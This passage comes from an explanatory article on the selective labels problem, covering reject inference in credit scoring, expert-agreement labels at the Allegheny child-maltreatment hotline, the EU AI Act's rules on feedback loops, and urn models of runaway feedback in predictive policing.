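where v and w stand for all the unrecorded influences on approval and default. The method assumes that v and w follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ = 0, outcomes are missing at random. If staff have useful private information, ρ is negative, because whatever makes them more willing to approve someone also makes that person less likely to default.

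Heckman's original method is for outcomes measured on a scale, such as the amount a borrower fails to repay. The lender first estimates the approval equation. It then adds a correction to the outcome equation, equal to the average of w among approved applicants:

$$E[w \mid X, D=1] = \rho\,\sigma_w\,\frac{\phi(a^\top X)}{\Phi(a^\top X)}.$$

Here $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of w, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of the point where φ is measured, which equals the chance of approval. The fraction is about 0.2 for applicants with a 90% chance of approval and 0.8 for those with a 50% chance. The correction is larger for the second group because their approval is stronger evidence about their unrecorded qualities. To estimate ρ reliably, the lender also needs a variable that affects approval but not repayment, much as the assignment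 of a judge affects release. Without one, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution.

In self-learning, the lender trains a model on approved loans, uses it to label the refused applicants with the most confident predictions, adds them to the training data and repeats. Mistakes can accumulate because each round uses the previous round's predicted labels as if they were observed outcomes.

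Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious version. It first discards the refused applicants who look least like approved ones, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who look most like approved ones, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then scores a random batch of the remaining applicants and labels only those with the highest and lowest risk, marking more as defaulters than as repayers. Boosted trees are trained on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until their estimated performance stops improving. The method assumes that a model trained on approved loans can identify at least some of the very safe and very risky refused applicants.

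### A modest gain from reject inference

The team trained scorecards with each method and tested them on Monedo's random loans:

| Training method | AUROC | Default rate among those the scorecard would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loans only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All refused applicants labelled as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Score cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's correction, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
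| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Cautious self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Cautious self-learning prevented 1.8 defaults per 100 loans compared with ignoring the refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that this is worth $2.97 on an average loan of $375. The other methods made little difference or did harm. Kozodoi and colleagues designed cautious self-learning and ran this comparison themselves, using one lender's data, so another lender might not see the same gain.

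In the simulations, the best versions of self-learning labelled only about 3–9% of refused applicants. Methods that labelled every refused applicant made the training data look like the whole population but often produced worse scorecards, because so many of the labels were wrong.

Heckman's correction beat self-learning in the simulations only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the scorecard's decisions. With few overrides, it did very badly. Monedo's approvals were fully automatic, which may be why the correction added almost nothing there. A bank whose loan officers often overrule the scorecard might benefit more from the correction, but the bank would have to know how often they do so for reasons not recorded in its data.

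### Evaluating a scorecard with guessed outcomes

Kozodoi and colleagues gained much more by changing how a lender evaluates a scorecard. Their method, Bayesian evaluation, adds refused applicants to the test data and starts from a prior probability of default for each one. The lender can take this prior from the scorecard originally used to refuse them.

Suppose a new scorecard would approve 500 past applicants. The lender had approved 400 of them, of whom 32 defaulted, and refused the other 100. The old scorecard gave each refused applicant a 30% risk of default. To estimate the new scorecard's default rate, a computer uses that probability to draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, then calculates the default rate across all 500. It repeats this until the average rate barely changes. The average settles near 12.4%, or 62 defaults, compared with 8% for the 400 recorded loans alone.

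To estimate a default rate, the lender could skip the draws and add 30 expected defaults. The draws are useful for measures such as AUROC, which depend on how every defaulter ranks against every repayer.

Because this method gets no evidence about the refused applicants, it cannot revise its prior as Bayesian methods normally do, and any error in the prior passes into the result. If the 100 refused applicants really have a 50% risk, the new scorecard's true default rate is 16.4%, and no number of draws will reveal it. Taking the prior from the scorecard under test would also be a mistake, because the invented outcomes would then tend to agree with its predictions.

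Even so, the method did well on Monedo's random loans. Its estimates were typically off by 0.011 for AUROC and 1.3 percentage points for the default rate, compared with 0.123 and 3.6 points for tests on approved loans alone. Reweighting the approved loans hardly helped, with errors of 0.128 and 3.2 points.

In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues made the prior less accurate by flipping some of the guessed outcomes or by making all the risks too high or too low. The estimates got worse but were still more accurate than those from tests on approved loans alone. A lender that leaves refused applicants out of its test is in effect assuming that they behave like approved ones. If most refused applicants would default, even an inaccurate scorecard's predictions can easily be closer to the truth than that assumption.

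### Is the profit gain really 8%?

A lender can use these estimates to decide how many applicants to approve. If the loan amount is A, the interest rate is i, the default rate is p, and the lender loses a share L of what a defaulter owes, then

$$\text{profit per loan} = A\,[(1+i)(1-pL)-1].$$

Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan amount (A) of $375 and an average interest rate (i) of 17.33%. If the loss given default (L) is 50%, the lender breaks even at a default rate of 29.5%. Suppose the lender uses data from approved loans to estimate that 25% of a further group of applicants will default. It then expects to make an average of $10 per loan. If 40% default instead, it loses an average of $23 per loan.

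In simulated choices between approval rates of 10% and 50%, Bayesian evaluation raised profit by $29.27 per loan when L was 50%. That gain is about 8% of the $375 loan, although Kozodoi and colleagues describe it as a profit improvement of about 8%. It would be 8% of the profit only if the lender were making $366 per loan, but a loan earns only $65 in interest when the borrower repays in full.

Even as a share of the loan, the figure doesn't quite match the rest of the results. Elsewhere the team reports a gain of at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. That would still be several times the $2.97 gain from better training, but it applies only when a lender is resetting its approval rate. The gain nearly disappears when defaults cost very little or almost the whole loan, because every evaluation method then leads to the same approval rate.

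### Retraining when applicants respond to the model

Applicants may respond to a scorecard, for instance by paying off a credit card before they apply. Research on performative prediction studies models that change the population they are meant to predict. Let θ be a model's parameters and $P_\theta$ the population that results from using it. A lender that retrains on its latest population chooses

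$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\; E_{P_{\theta_t}}[\ell(X,Y^*,\theta)],$$

where ℓ is the loss, a penalty for inaccurate predictions. If the population responds mildly enough, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, which is the best model for the population it produces. Another model might still do better by producing a different population.

That result assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues study what happens when it sees outcomes only for accepted applicants. In their two-type example, where every applicant would repay but the lender refuses the nine-tenths with the feature value −1, retraining goes wrong even though the population never changes. Here Y\* = 1 means repayment. With everyone's outcomes, the average loss is

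$$0.9\log(1+e^{\theta})+0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta}).$$

The slope of the loss across all applicants is σ(θ) − 0.1, where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for every θ the lender may choose, this loss rises with θ and is lowest at θ = 0. Among accepted applicants, the loss is only log(1 + e^−θ), which falls as θ rises, so retraining on their records sets θ to its maximum, B. If B is 3, raising θ from 0 to 3 reduces the loss on the lender's records from 0.69 to 0.05 but increases the loss across all applicants from 0.69 to 2.75.

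### Preparing for the worst among refused applicants

The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose is a form of bounds. Suppose the lender knows that a refused applicant's chance of repaying lies between l(x) and u(x), which could be as wide as 0 to 1. The expected loss for that applicant changes in a straight line with the chance of repayment, so its largest value is at one of the two limits. A smooth formula that is never below this largest value is

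$$\bar\ell(x,\theta)=\ell(x,0,\theta)+\log\!\left(e^{\,l(x)\Delta(x,\theta)}+e^{\,u(x)\Delta(x,\theta)}\right),$$

where $\Delta(x,\theta)=\ell(x,1,\theta)-\ell(x,0,\theta)$ is the difference between the loss if the applicant repays and the loss if not. The lender retrains using the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and this worst-case loss for refused ones.

In the two-type example, limits of 0 and 1 give a θ of about 0.1, however large B is. This is close to the right answer of 0, but the lender still refuses nine-tenths of applicants, because any θ above zero has that effect. If the lender can use outside knowledge to rule out repayment rates below one in nine for those applicants, the method gives exactly 0 and everyone gets a loan.

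Valdrighi and colleagues prove a limit on the error from one round of retraining. For logistic regression, the distance between the parameters it produces and those that full data would produce is at most

$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,E\big[(1-D)\,(u(X)-l(X))\big],$$

where R is the greatest length of an applicant's list of features, treated as a vector, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The error is small if the lender refuses few people or has narrow limits for those it refuses. Errors can build up over many rounds. If κ is the largest one-round error and η, which must be below 1, measures how strongly each model influences the next, the parameters eventually stay within κ/(1 − η) of the stable model. With η at 0.5, the distance can be twice the one-round error. But the guarantee covers parameters, not decisions, and in the two-type example a tiny difference in θ decides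 whether most applicants get a loan.

The lender can narrow the limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Let $L_x$ be the most that the chance of repaying can change per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If $L_x$ is 0.15 and a refused applicant is one unit away from an accepted group that repays 70% of the time, the refused applicant's chance of repaying is between 55% and 85%.

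In the lending experiment, a simulated lender retrained its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants per round. Valdrighi and colleagues took the initial scores and repayment rates from FICO credit score data and let applicants' scores change in response to the model. The objective also penalized differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants. The cautious method performed almost as well as a lender with everyone's outcomes, and the average gap between the limits shrank to 0.08. Retraining only on accepted applicants did worse, and using three rounds of their data instead of one hardly helped, because the additional rounds also lacked outcomes for rejected applicants. An estimator that needs overlap failed completely.

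The simulated lender was given $L_x$ in advance. A real lender can't learn it from approved loans alone, because repayment might drop suddenly just below the cut-off. Setting the value 50% too high or too low made no visible difference to the final loss. Valdrighi and colleagues also estimated it from 2,000 random acceptances, which gave 0.287 against a true value of 0.15 and increased the loss by only 0.001. With 200 random acceptances the estimate was 0.457, so even this method benefits from a fair number of exploratory loans.

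### How a fixed cut-off gets stuck

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank that knows applicants' FICO scores but not how likely applicants with each score are to repay. The bank profits on a group if at least 70% of its members repay. It first lends only to applicants above a cautiously chosen score, records who repays, fits a logistic regression to those outcomes, and then approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70%.

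When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting rule was essentially useless, even with 10,000 sampled scores. The model had learned from a narrow range of good borrowers, and its predictions were wrong for the rest. These rules also approved Black and white applicants at equal rates, so a fairness check on approval rates would not have revealed a problem. Lower starting cut-offs could lead to nearly the best possible rule.

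Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that some learning methods can never correct an initial cut-off that is too strict. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants scoring above 700, when lending to those above 620 would be profitable, and its model predicts every recorded outcome correctly. A method that changes only in response to recorded mistakes will never lower the cut-off. Real lenders' models do make mistakes that appear in the records, and a logistic regression may lower the cut-off by extrapolating, so the cut-off does not always stay too high. But even if it falls to the right level, the bank could not have confirmed from its earlier records that lending to the additional applicants would be profitable.

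The bank can avoid this problem by giving every applicant some chance of approval. It might approve all applicants above the cut-off and a random 2% of those below it, then count each loan below the cut-off 50 times. If it approves 20 of 1,000 low scorers and 15 repay, it estimates that 750 of the 1,000 would have repaid. With so few loans, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. Approving every fiftieth low scorer would also work, as long as an applicant's place in the queue is unrelated to risk.

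### Starting generously and tightening up

A lender can also explore without randomising. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) considers a lender who values future profit less than present profit and whose applicants all look alike, with an unknown chance of repaying. The lender's best policy is to accept everyone at first, provided the prospects aren't too poor, and to stop for good if the estimated repayment rate falls below a threshold. The threshold starts below the break-even rate and rises towards it as outcomes arrive, because there is less left to learn from each further loan. In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) works out how quickly the threshold rises.

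A simplified example shows why making loans that look unprofitable can pay off. A lender earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $800 on a default. It thinks a new group of applicants is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 90% or 60%, so it expects to lose $50 per loan. It makes 20 trial loans, at an expected cost of $1,000, and will continue only if at least 16 borrowers repay. The information from the trial is worth about $43,000 in expected profit if 1,000 more such applicants follow, but less than the trial's cost if only 20 do.

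Even if the new applicants do repay 90% of the time, there is still a 4% chance that 15 or fewer of the 20 borrowers repay. In that case, the lender turns this group away for good and never learns of its mistake. Wei finds that if the lender counts distant profits as much as immediate ones, it should never stop accepting applicants entirely, because long-term gains eventually outweigh any short-term loss.

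### What exploratory loans cost

At a default rate of 66%, and on the average terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume, each of Monedo's random loans loses about $80, or roughly $158,000 in all. If Bayesian evaluation gains $21 to $29 a loan, a lender would need about 5,400 to 7,400 loans to recover that loss. Bayesian evaluation doesn't require random loans, but Monedo needed them to check whether its results were accurate.

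A lender could often spend less than Monedo did. Monedo's 1,967 loans were enough to estimate the overall default rate to within about two percentage points, and 200 would have been enough to estimate it to within about seven. Comparing two similar scorecards requires more loans than that, but a lender considering only a slightly lower cut-off could make test loans just below the current one and leave out the applicants who are almost certain to default. It could also make the test loans smaller, although people who repay $100 may not repay $1,000.

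Random lending can also hurt borrowers, since a default can damage their credit record and make the next loan harder to get. About 1,300 of the people who got Monedo's random loans, or two-thirds, fell at least three months behind. That is some 530 more than if the company had made the same number of loans at its usual standard. The other third repaid, and Monedo would normally have refused many of them.

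Random approval also raises a fairness objection because it treats identical applicants differently. Kilbertus and colleagues note that lenders may also find it wasteful to randomly refuse people who seem likely to repay. Their policy for such cases approves everyone above a threshold and randomises only below it. Wei's policy does not randomise, but it is more lenient with early applicants, so it may refuse later applicants who are identical to those it approved earlier.

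Reject inference and Bayesian evaluation avoid these loans, but they require the lender to store data about people it turned away. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that this raises difficult privacy questions.

### Feedback loops under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under Article 15(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they go into use must remove or minimise the risk that "possibly biased outputs" shape the system's later inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops. A scorecard whose refusals determine its next training data appears to fit that description. Article 15(4) doesn't specify these measures, so a lender might try random approvals, worst-case retraining or something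 else.

These duties do not apply to credit scoring yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 amendment postponed the main obligations for this category of high-risk system by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The delay also covers the Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

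Article 15(4) is less clear about a lender that uses a fixed scorecard for a year and then replaces it with one trained on that year's approved loans. The lender could argue that the provision doesn't apply because neither scorecard learns while in use. But the lender's refusals shape the next model just as they would in a system that updates every night.

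## A child-maltreatment hotline: learning from what screeners agree on

A lender that refuses everyone below a scorecard's cut-off has no outcomes for those applicants. Outcomes can also be missing when experienced staff all make the same decision about a certain kind of case. In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed treating the staff's agreement as evidence of the missing outcomes. They tested this method on records from the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

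### Screening a report in or out

The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse. For other reports, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener recommends whether to screen the report in (D = 1) and a supervisor approves the decision. If the report is screened in, an investigator goes to the home, and in severe cases a court may then order the child placed in foster care.

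Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, analysed 79,725 of these discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Staff screened in 44% of them, and 9.2% of the screened-in reports led to a removal within three months.

The recorded features X include more than 800 facts from county databases, such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare, jails and public assistance. The private information U includes what the caller said, which the model never receives. Y\* = 1 means a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated.

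A child whose report is screened out can still enter foster care later, for instance after a new report. By a rough calculation from Rittenhouse and colleagues' totals, this happened within three months for about 2.4% of screened-out reports. The county therefore learns of some serious cases it missed, but not what an investigation would have found in the rest.

### Why weighting fails when experts agree

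Suppose the hotline gets 300 reports about untidy gardens at homes with no earlier county involvement, and screeners dismiss all of them using only the recorded facts. There is then no overlap for this group, so inverse probability weighting can't be used because there are no investigated reports to represent it.

The easier a case is for an expert to dismiss, the less likely it is to appear in the training data. A model trained on the investigated families can score the other 300 only by extrapolating from families that looked worrying enough to visit.

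### Using an agreed decision as a label

The remedy in the 2018 paper starts with a model that predicts the screeners' decisions from X. This model has no missing labels, because the county records a decision for every report. The next step is to find reports with a predicted chance of screening in below 5%. These join the training data with the screener's decision as their label, so a screen-out counts as "no placement". Investigated reports keep their recorded outcomes. In symbols, the training set is

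$$\{(x_i,Y_i^*):D_i=1\}\;\cup\;\{(x_i,D_i):\hat P(D=1\mid x_i)<0.05\}.$$

The 300 reports about gardens would count as examples of no placement. Reports on which screeners disagree still need weighting, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random.

On the real hotline data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found almost no change in performance. The model could confidently predict many screen-ins but few screen-outs, so it added few labels. They then altered the data so that every report whose predicted chance of being screened in was 90% or less counted as both screened out and safe. A model trained only on the remaining outcomes did badly on those reports. The added labels largely corrected this, but the alteration had made the screen-outs correct by definition.

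### Agreement among people who never saw the same report

A high predicted probability of a decision doesn't always mean that many screeners agree on it. Only one screener handles each call, and the night shift may get different calls from the day shift. If one person handles nearly all reports of a certain kind and always dismisses them, the model will predict dismissal with high probability.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, address this by measuring how much each prediction depends on each screener. They imagine giving one screener's past cases slightly more weight in training and calculate how far the prediction would move. For screener h with n_h cases, the influence on a report with features x is

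$$I_h(x)=\frac{1}{n_h}\left.\frac{\partial \hat P(D=1\mid x)}{\partial \varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0},$$

where each of that screener's cases has weight 1 + ε and everyone else's has weight 1. A formula based on the slope and curvature of the model's loss gives this number without retraining. It works for logistic regression and neural networks but not directly for decision trees.

In the hotline study, a report counted as agreed if the model gave the screener's actual decision a probability above 95% and the prediction met one of two conditions. Either no screener had more than a negligible influence on it, or the influence was spread across several screeners and more than 80% of it pushed towards the predicted decision. The researchers measured the spread by ranking screeners from most to least influential and averaging the ranks, weighted by influence. The average had to exceed 4,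 which would take at least eight screeners if they all had equal influence.

The later paper also changes what the model learns. Foster placement is a narrow measure of risk, because many children in danger can stay at home if the family gets help. The researchers therefore use agreement in both directions, which they call label amalgamation. If A is the set of agreed reports, the new label is

$$Y_i^A=\begin{cases}D_i & \text{if } x_i\in A,\\ Y_i^* & \text{otherwise, where recorded.}\end{cases}$$

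When screeners agree to screen out a call, their decision fills in the missing outcome. A call they agree to screen in counts as high risk even if the investigation ended without a placement, so their agreement can overwrite a recorded outcome.

### Simulated triage

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method where they knew the right answers by simulating 20 experts who decided which emergency patients needed priority care. The patients' vital signs came from real records. The model's recorded outcome was hospital admission, but patients who were over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority. In five scenarios, the experts judged the older patients and those in severe pain well, but guessed or were often wrong about younger patients without pain who would be admitted. In another scenario, every expert denied priority care to every woman.

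The table gives each model's AUROC for true need. "Selective" means the training data included outcomes only for patients the experts had prioritised.

| Training method | Five error scenarios, all outcomes | Five error scenarios, selective | All women turned away, all outcomes | All women turned away, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Expert decisions | 0.43–0.55 | 0.43–0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
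| Learned deferral | 0.77 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Label amalgamation | 0.86 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Label amalgamation did best in the error scenarios, where the experts were nearly always right when they agreed. A hybrid that switched between a model of the decisions and a model of the outcomes did no better than using recorded outcomes alone.

Selective labels hurt learned deferral the most. This method trains a model to hand over cases that a person seems more likely to get right. The damage may have occurred because the training data included the experts' false alarms but none of the patients they had wrongly turned away, so the model would overestimate their accuracy. In the error scenarios, its AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.06 above that of a model that imitated the experts.

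The researchers also simulated three kinds of bias against women that fell short of unanimity. In one, half the experts turned away every woman. In another, all the experts were biased but still prioritised some women. In the third, one expert saw 95% of the women and turned them all away. With selective labels, learned deferral scored 0.51 to 0.64 in these scenarios, while amalgamation scored 0.79 to 0.80, slightly better than recorded outcomes alone.

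The third scenario also shows why the influence test matters. With all outcomes available, amalgamation scored 0.60 when the test required only 10% of the influence to push towards the predicted decision, because the model learned one expert's prejudice as if it were a consensus. Amalgamation scored about 0.80 with thresholds from 20% to 80%.

### Results on the hotline

The later hotline study used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a risk model. The screened-out calls lacked outcomes, so De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't calculate AUROC for all calls. They instead ranked the screened-in calls by each model's score and looked at what happened to the top 25%. Besides placement, they counted cases where the investigator substantiated the allegation and cases where the county offered the family services. They kept both outcomes out of the training data.

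A model trained on placement predicted future placements well but often gave low priority to families who later received services. A model trained on the screeners' decisions was better at identifying those families but worse at predicting placements. Amalgamation found considerably more substantiated cases and families offered services than the placement model did, and almost as many placements. Learned deferral matched amalgamation on placements but did significantly worse on the other two outcomes.

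Filling in missing outcomes probably contributed little to this gain. The 2018 paper found few confident screen-outs in the county's data and many confident screen-ins, so most of the new labels probably replaced recorded outcomes. The test supports the view that screeners notice kinds of risk that placement doesn't capture. But it covered only screened-in calls, so it can't show whether the children they agreed to screen out were safe.

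### Knowledge or prejudice?

Amalgamation helps only if, among the agreed reports, the screeners' decisions are a better guide to risk than the outcomes they replace. Agreed screen-outs usually have no recorded outcome to compare with the decision. If 60 of the 300 families in the example needed help, the training data would look the same as if none did. Guerdan and colleagues list the method among techniques whose simplifying assumptions may not hold in practice.

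The screeners had little chance to learn from experience because, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they didn't find out what happened to either the families they screened in or those they screened out. Their agreement could therefore come from training, office policy or a shared stereotype as easily as from knowledge of which children came to harm.

Some evidence suggests that screeners' judgement was useful. The county began showing them a risk score in 2016, and a technical fault made some scores wrong during the first year. The county's Department of Human Services reports that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the faulty ones they were shown (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The correct scores are themselves only predictions, but screeners were evidently picking up relevant information on their own.

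Rittenhouse and colleagues also found evidence of bias. They estimate that, before the county introduced the score, staff were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. They measured that potential by whether the child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. Screening out a report reveals this outcome, but it is hidden for many of the investigated children, so the researchers could only calculate bounds.

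A gap of that size would not usually be enough to reach the 95% standard for agreement, but it could matter near the threshold. If staff screen in 96% of Black families and 90% of white families with the same kind of record, amalgamation could label the Black families high risk while leaving the white families with their recorded outcomes, many of which would be "no placement".

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose checking whether amalgamation changes how often the model selects each group. In the simulations, amalgamation changed the gap between women's and men's selection rates by 10 to 21 percentage points when the experts' bias was not unanimous, and by 59 points when every expert turned away every woman. In that last scenario, the failure case they warn about, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.60. A large shift is a warning, but a smaller one could reflect either bias or a better measure of need,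 so they also want people who know the field to judge whether the experts' agreement should be trusted.

In the hotline data, calls involving a Black child made up 48.8% of the top-scoring quarter under the placement model and 50.0% under amalgamation. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that amalgamation neither worsens nor reduces racial bias. But the check only compares the two models, so it would not reveal a bias shared by both. Substantiation and services also depend on the judgement of investigators, who may share the screeners' assumptions.

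Outcomes from outside the child-protection system are a better test. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection risk score, compared the score with state hospital records that the tool's developers didn't have. In the control group, children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds that can indicate maltreatment. A hospital can record an injury whether or not a screener sent an investigator, so the same records could show whether children in agreed screen-outs were later hurt. The records would miss neglect that never led to a hospital visit.

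### The Allegheny tool in 2026

The county still uses its risk model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts court-ordered removal, the narrow outcome that amalgamation was meant to supplement.

Rittenhouse and colleagues find that introducing the tool reduced the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they were partly evaluating their own work.

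Other agencies may soon adopt similar models. In May 2026, the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF) announced $6 million for pilots of predictive analytics in child welfare (ACF, 2026). It planned ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000, with applications due in July (*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants*, 2026).

Staff may not follow the scores closely. In transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, Wildeman (2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*) found that caseworkers paid attention to very high or low scores, ignored middling ones and rarely changed a decision to match a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that staff might trust a model more if it didn't contradict them on cases where they felt sure.

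The Allegheny tool shows a score and, in some cases, also sets a default decision, which would complicate any attempt to use amalgamation on recent data. As of 2024, according to Allegheny County DHS, the default was "screen in" for scores of 18 to 20 if the household included a child under 16, and "screen out" for scores of 12 or below if every child was at least seven. Supervisors could override either default and regularly did.

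If staff accepted nearly all the defaults for some kind of report, their decisions would look like expert agreement even though the old model had produced them. A new model trained on those labels could repeat the old one's mistakes. The influence test wouldn't detect the problem, because every screener works with the same defaults. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this feedback loop by using calls from before the tool existed.

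## Police patrols and tax audits: outcomes found only where someone looks

A police department that sends patrols wherever its records show the most crime will record still more crime in those places, which creates a feedback loop. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could create a similar loop through its targeted audits, but it also audits some taxpayers at random.

### Drawing balls to send a patrol

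In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a police department with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds balls marked A or B, which stand for the crimes on record in each district. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball for that district. Crimes in the other district add no balls, because no officer is there to discover them.

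Suppose a patrol has a 50% chance of discovering a crime in either district, and the urn starts with two balls of each kind. The first four days might go like this:

| Day | Balls (A, B) | Chance of patrolling A | Patrol goes to | Crime discovered? | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 50% | A | Yes | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 60% | A | Yes | 4, 2 |
| 3 | 4, 2 | 67% | B | No | 4, 2 |
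| 4 | 4, 2 | 67% | A | Yes | 5, 2 |

On day 5 the officer has a 71% chance of going to A, although the districts have the same amount of crime.

When crime rates are equal, A's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If each district starts with two balls, there is about a one-in-five chance that one of them ends up with more than 80% of the patrols. If the urn starts with 20 balls for A and 10 for B, A's final share averages two-thirds. The department never learns that the crime rates are equal, because its patrols depend on early luck and old records.

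Now suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Let q be B's current share of the balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the two discovery rates. B's expected share of newly added balls is

$$\frac{q\,\lambda_B}{q\,\lambda_B+(1-q)\,\lambda_A}.$$

At q = 50%, B's share of new balls is 52.4%, which matches its true share of crime (11 of every 21 crimes). When q reaches 52.4%, B's share of new balls rises to 54.8%. B's extra crime is then counted twice, because each patrol there finds more crime and there are more patrols. B's share of new balls exceeds q whenever q is between 0 and 100%, so q keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the district with the higher crime rate ends up with all the patrols, however small the difference.

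That result describes the very long run. By a rough calculation, if the urn starts with ten balls of each kind and chance favours neither district, B would take more than a billion years of daily patrols to reach 90%. The loop runs much faster when the rates differ more or when the model discards old records, as many forecasting systems do. Discarding records also adds a danger, because a district that loses its last ball can never get another patrol, even if it has more crime.

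Concentrating patrols makes sense if the only goal is to discover as many crimes as possible. An officer who went to B every day would find 11 crimes in 100 days, compared with 10.5 from an even split. Ensign and colleagues instead assume that the goal is to send patrols in proportion to crime. The urn model fails at that, and a department that read its records as crime statistics would also conclude that A had almost no crime.

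### What residents' reports change

Police departments also record crimes that residents report, and these reports come from both districts wherever the officer is. The theorem omits them, though they make up much of the data that forecasting systems use. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of reports and discoveries is more usual, and extend the model to include both.

Let w be the weight on reports and 1 − w the weight on discoveries, and suppose that both occur in proportion to true crime. B's reports enter the data every day, but its discoveries enter only on the share q of days when the officer goes there. B's share of the balls settles where

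$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{\lambda_B\,[\,w+(1-w)\,q\,]}{\lambda_A\,[\,w+(1-w)(1-q)\,]}.$$

For the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, this gives:

| Weight on reports | B's eventual share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% (the correct share) | 52% |

Even a low weight on reports therefore weakens the loop a great deal, but any weight on discoveries still sends too many patrols to B. The complete runaway happens only if the department ignores reports or has none. This is more plausible for offences such as drug use, where there may be no victim to call the police.

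The table is also based on the assumption that people in both districts are equally likely to report a crime. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting rates vary by area and type of crime. If B's residents were twice as likely as A's to report a crime, allocating patrols by reports alone would send too many to B, even without a feedback loop.

### Throwing away some discoveries

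The correction is to draw a second ball whenever the officer discovers a crime, and to record the crime only if the second ball is for the other district. If p is A's share of the balls, the chance of adding a ball on a given day is

$$p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p)\ \text{ for A},\qquad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p\ \text{ for B}.$$

Both expressions contain the factor p(1 − p), so their ratio is $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$. New balls now arrive in proportion to crime, however uneven the patrols are.

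Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and discovers a crime on 10% of days in either place. The raw record has 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps each A discovery with probability 10% and each B discovery with probability 90%, which leaves about nine of each. A department could instead keep every discovery and use inverse probability weighting. When the data also include residents' reports, the department applies the correction only to discoveries, because reports don't depend on where the officer went.

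The correction discards 82 of the 100 discoveries in this example, and like weighting, it requires overlap. A department that always sent officers to the areas with the highest predicted crime, which Ensign and colleagues describe as the usual practice, would therefore need to choose some patrols at random.

### Simulated patrols in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, to look for drug crime. Ensign and colleagues reused their data, which combine police records with estimates of drug use from public health surveys. They compared the district with the most recorded incidents with the second-ranked district, and then with one chosen at random:

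| District | Incidents on record | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

Police had recorded 87 times as many incidents in the top district as in the randomly chosen one, but estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high.

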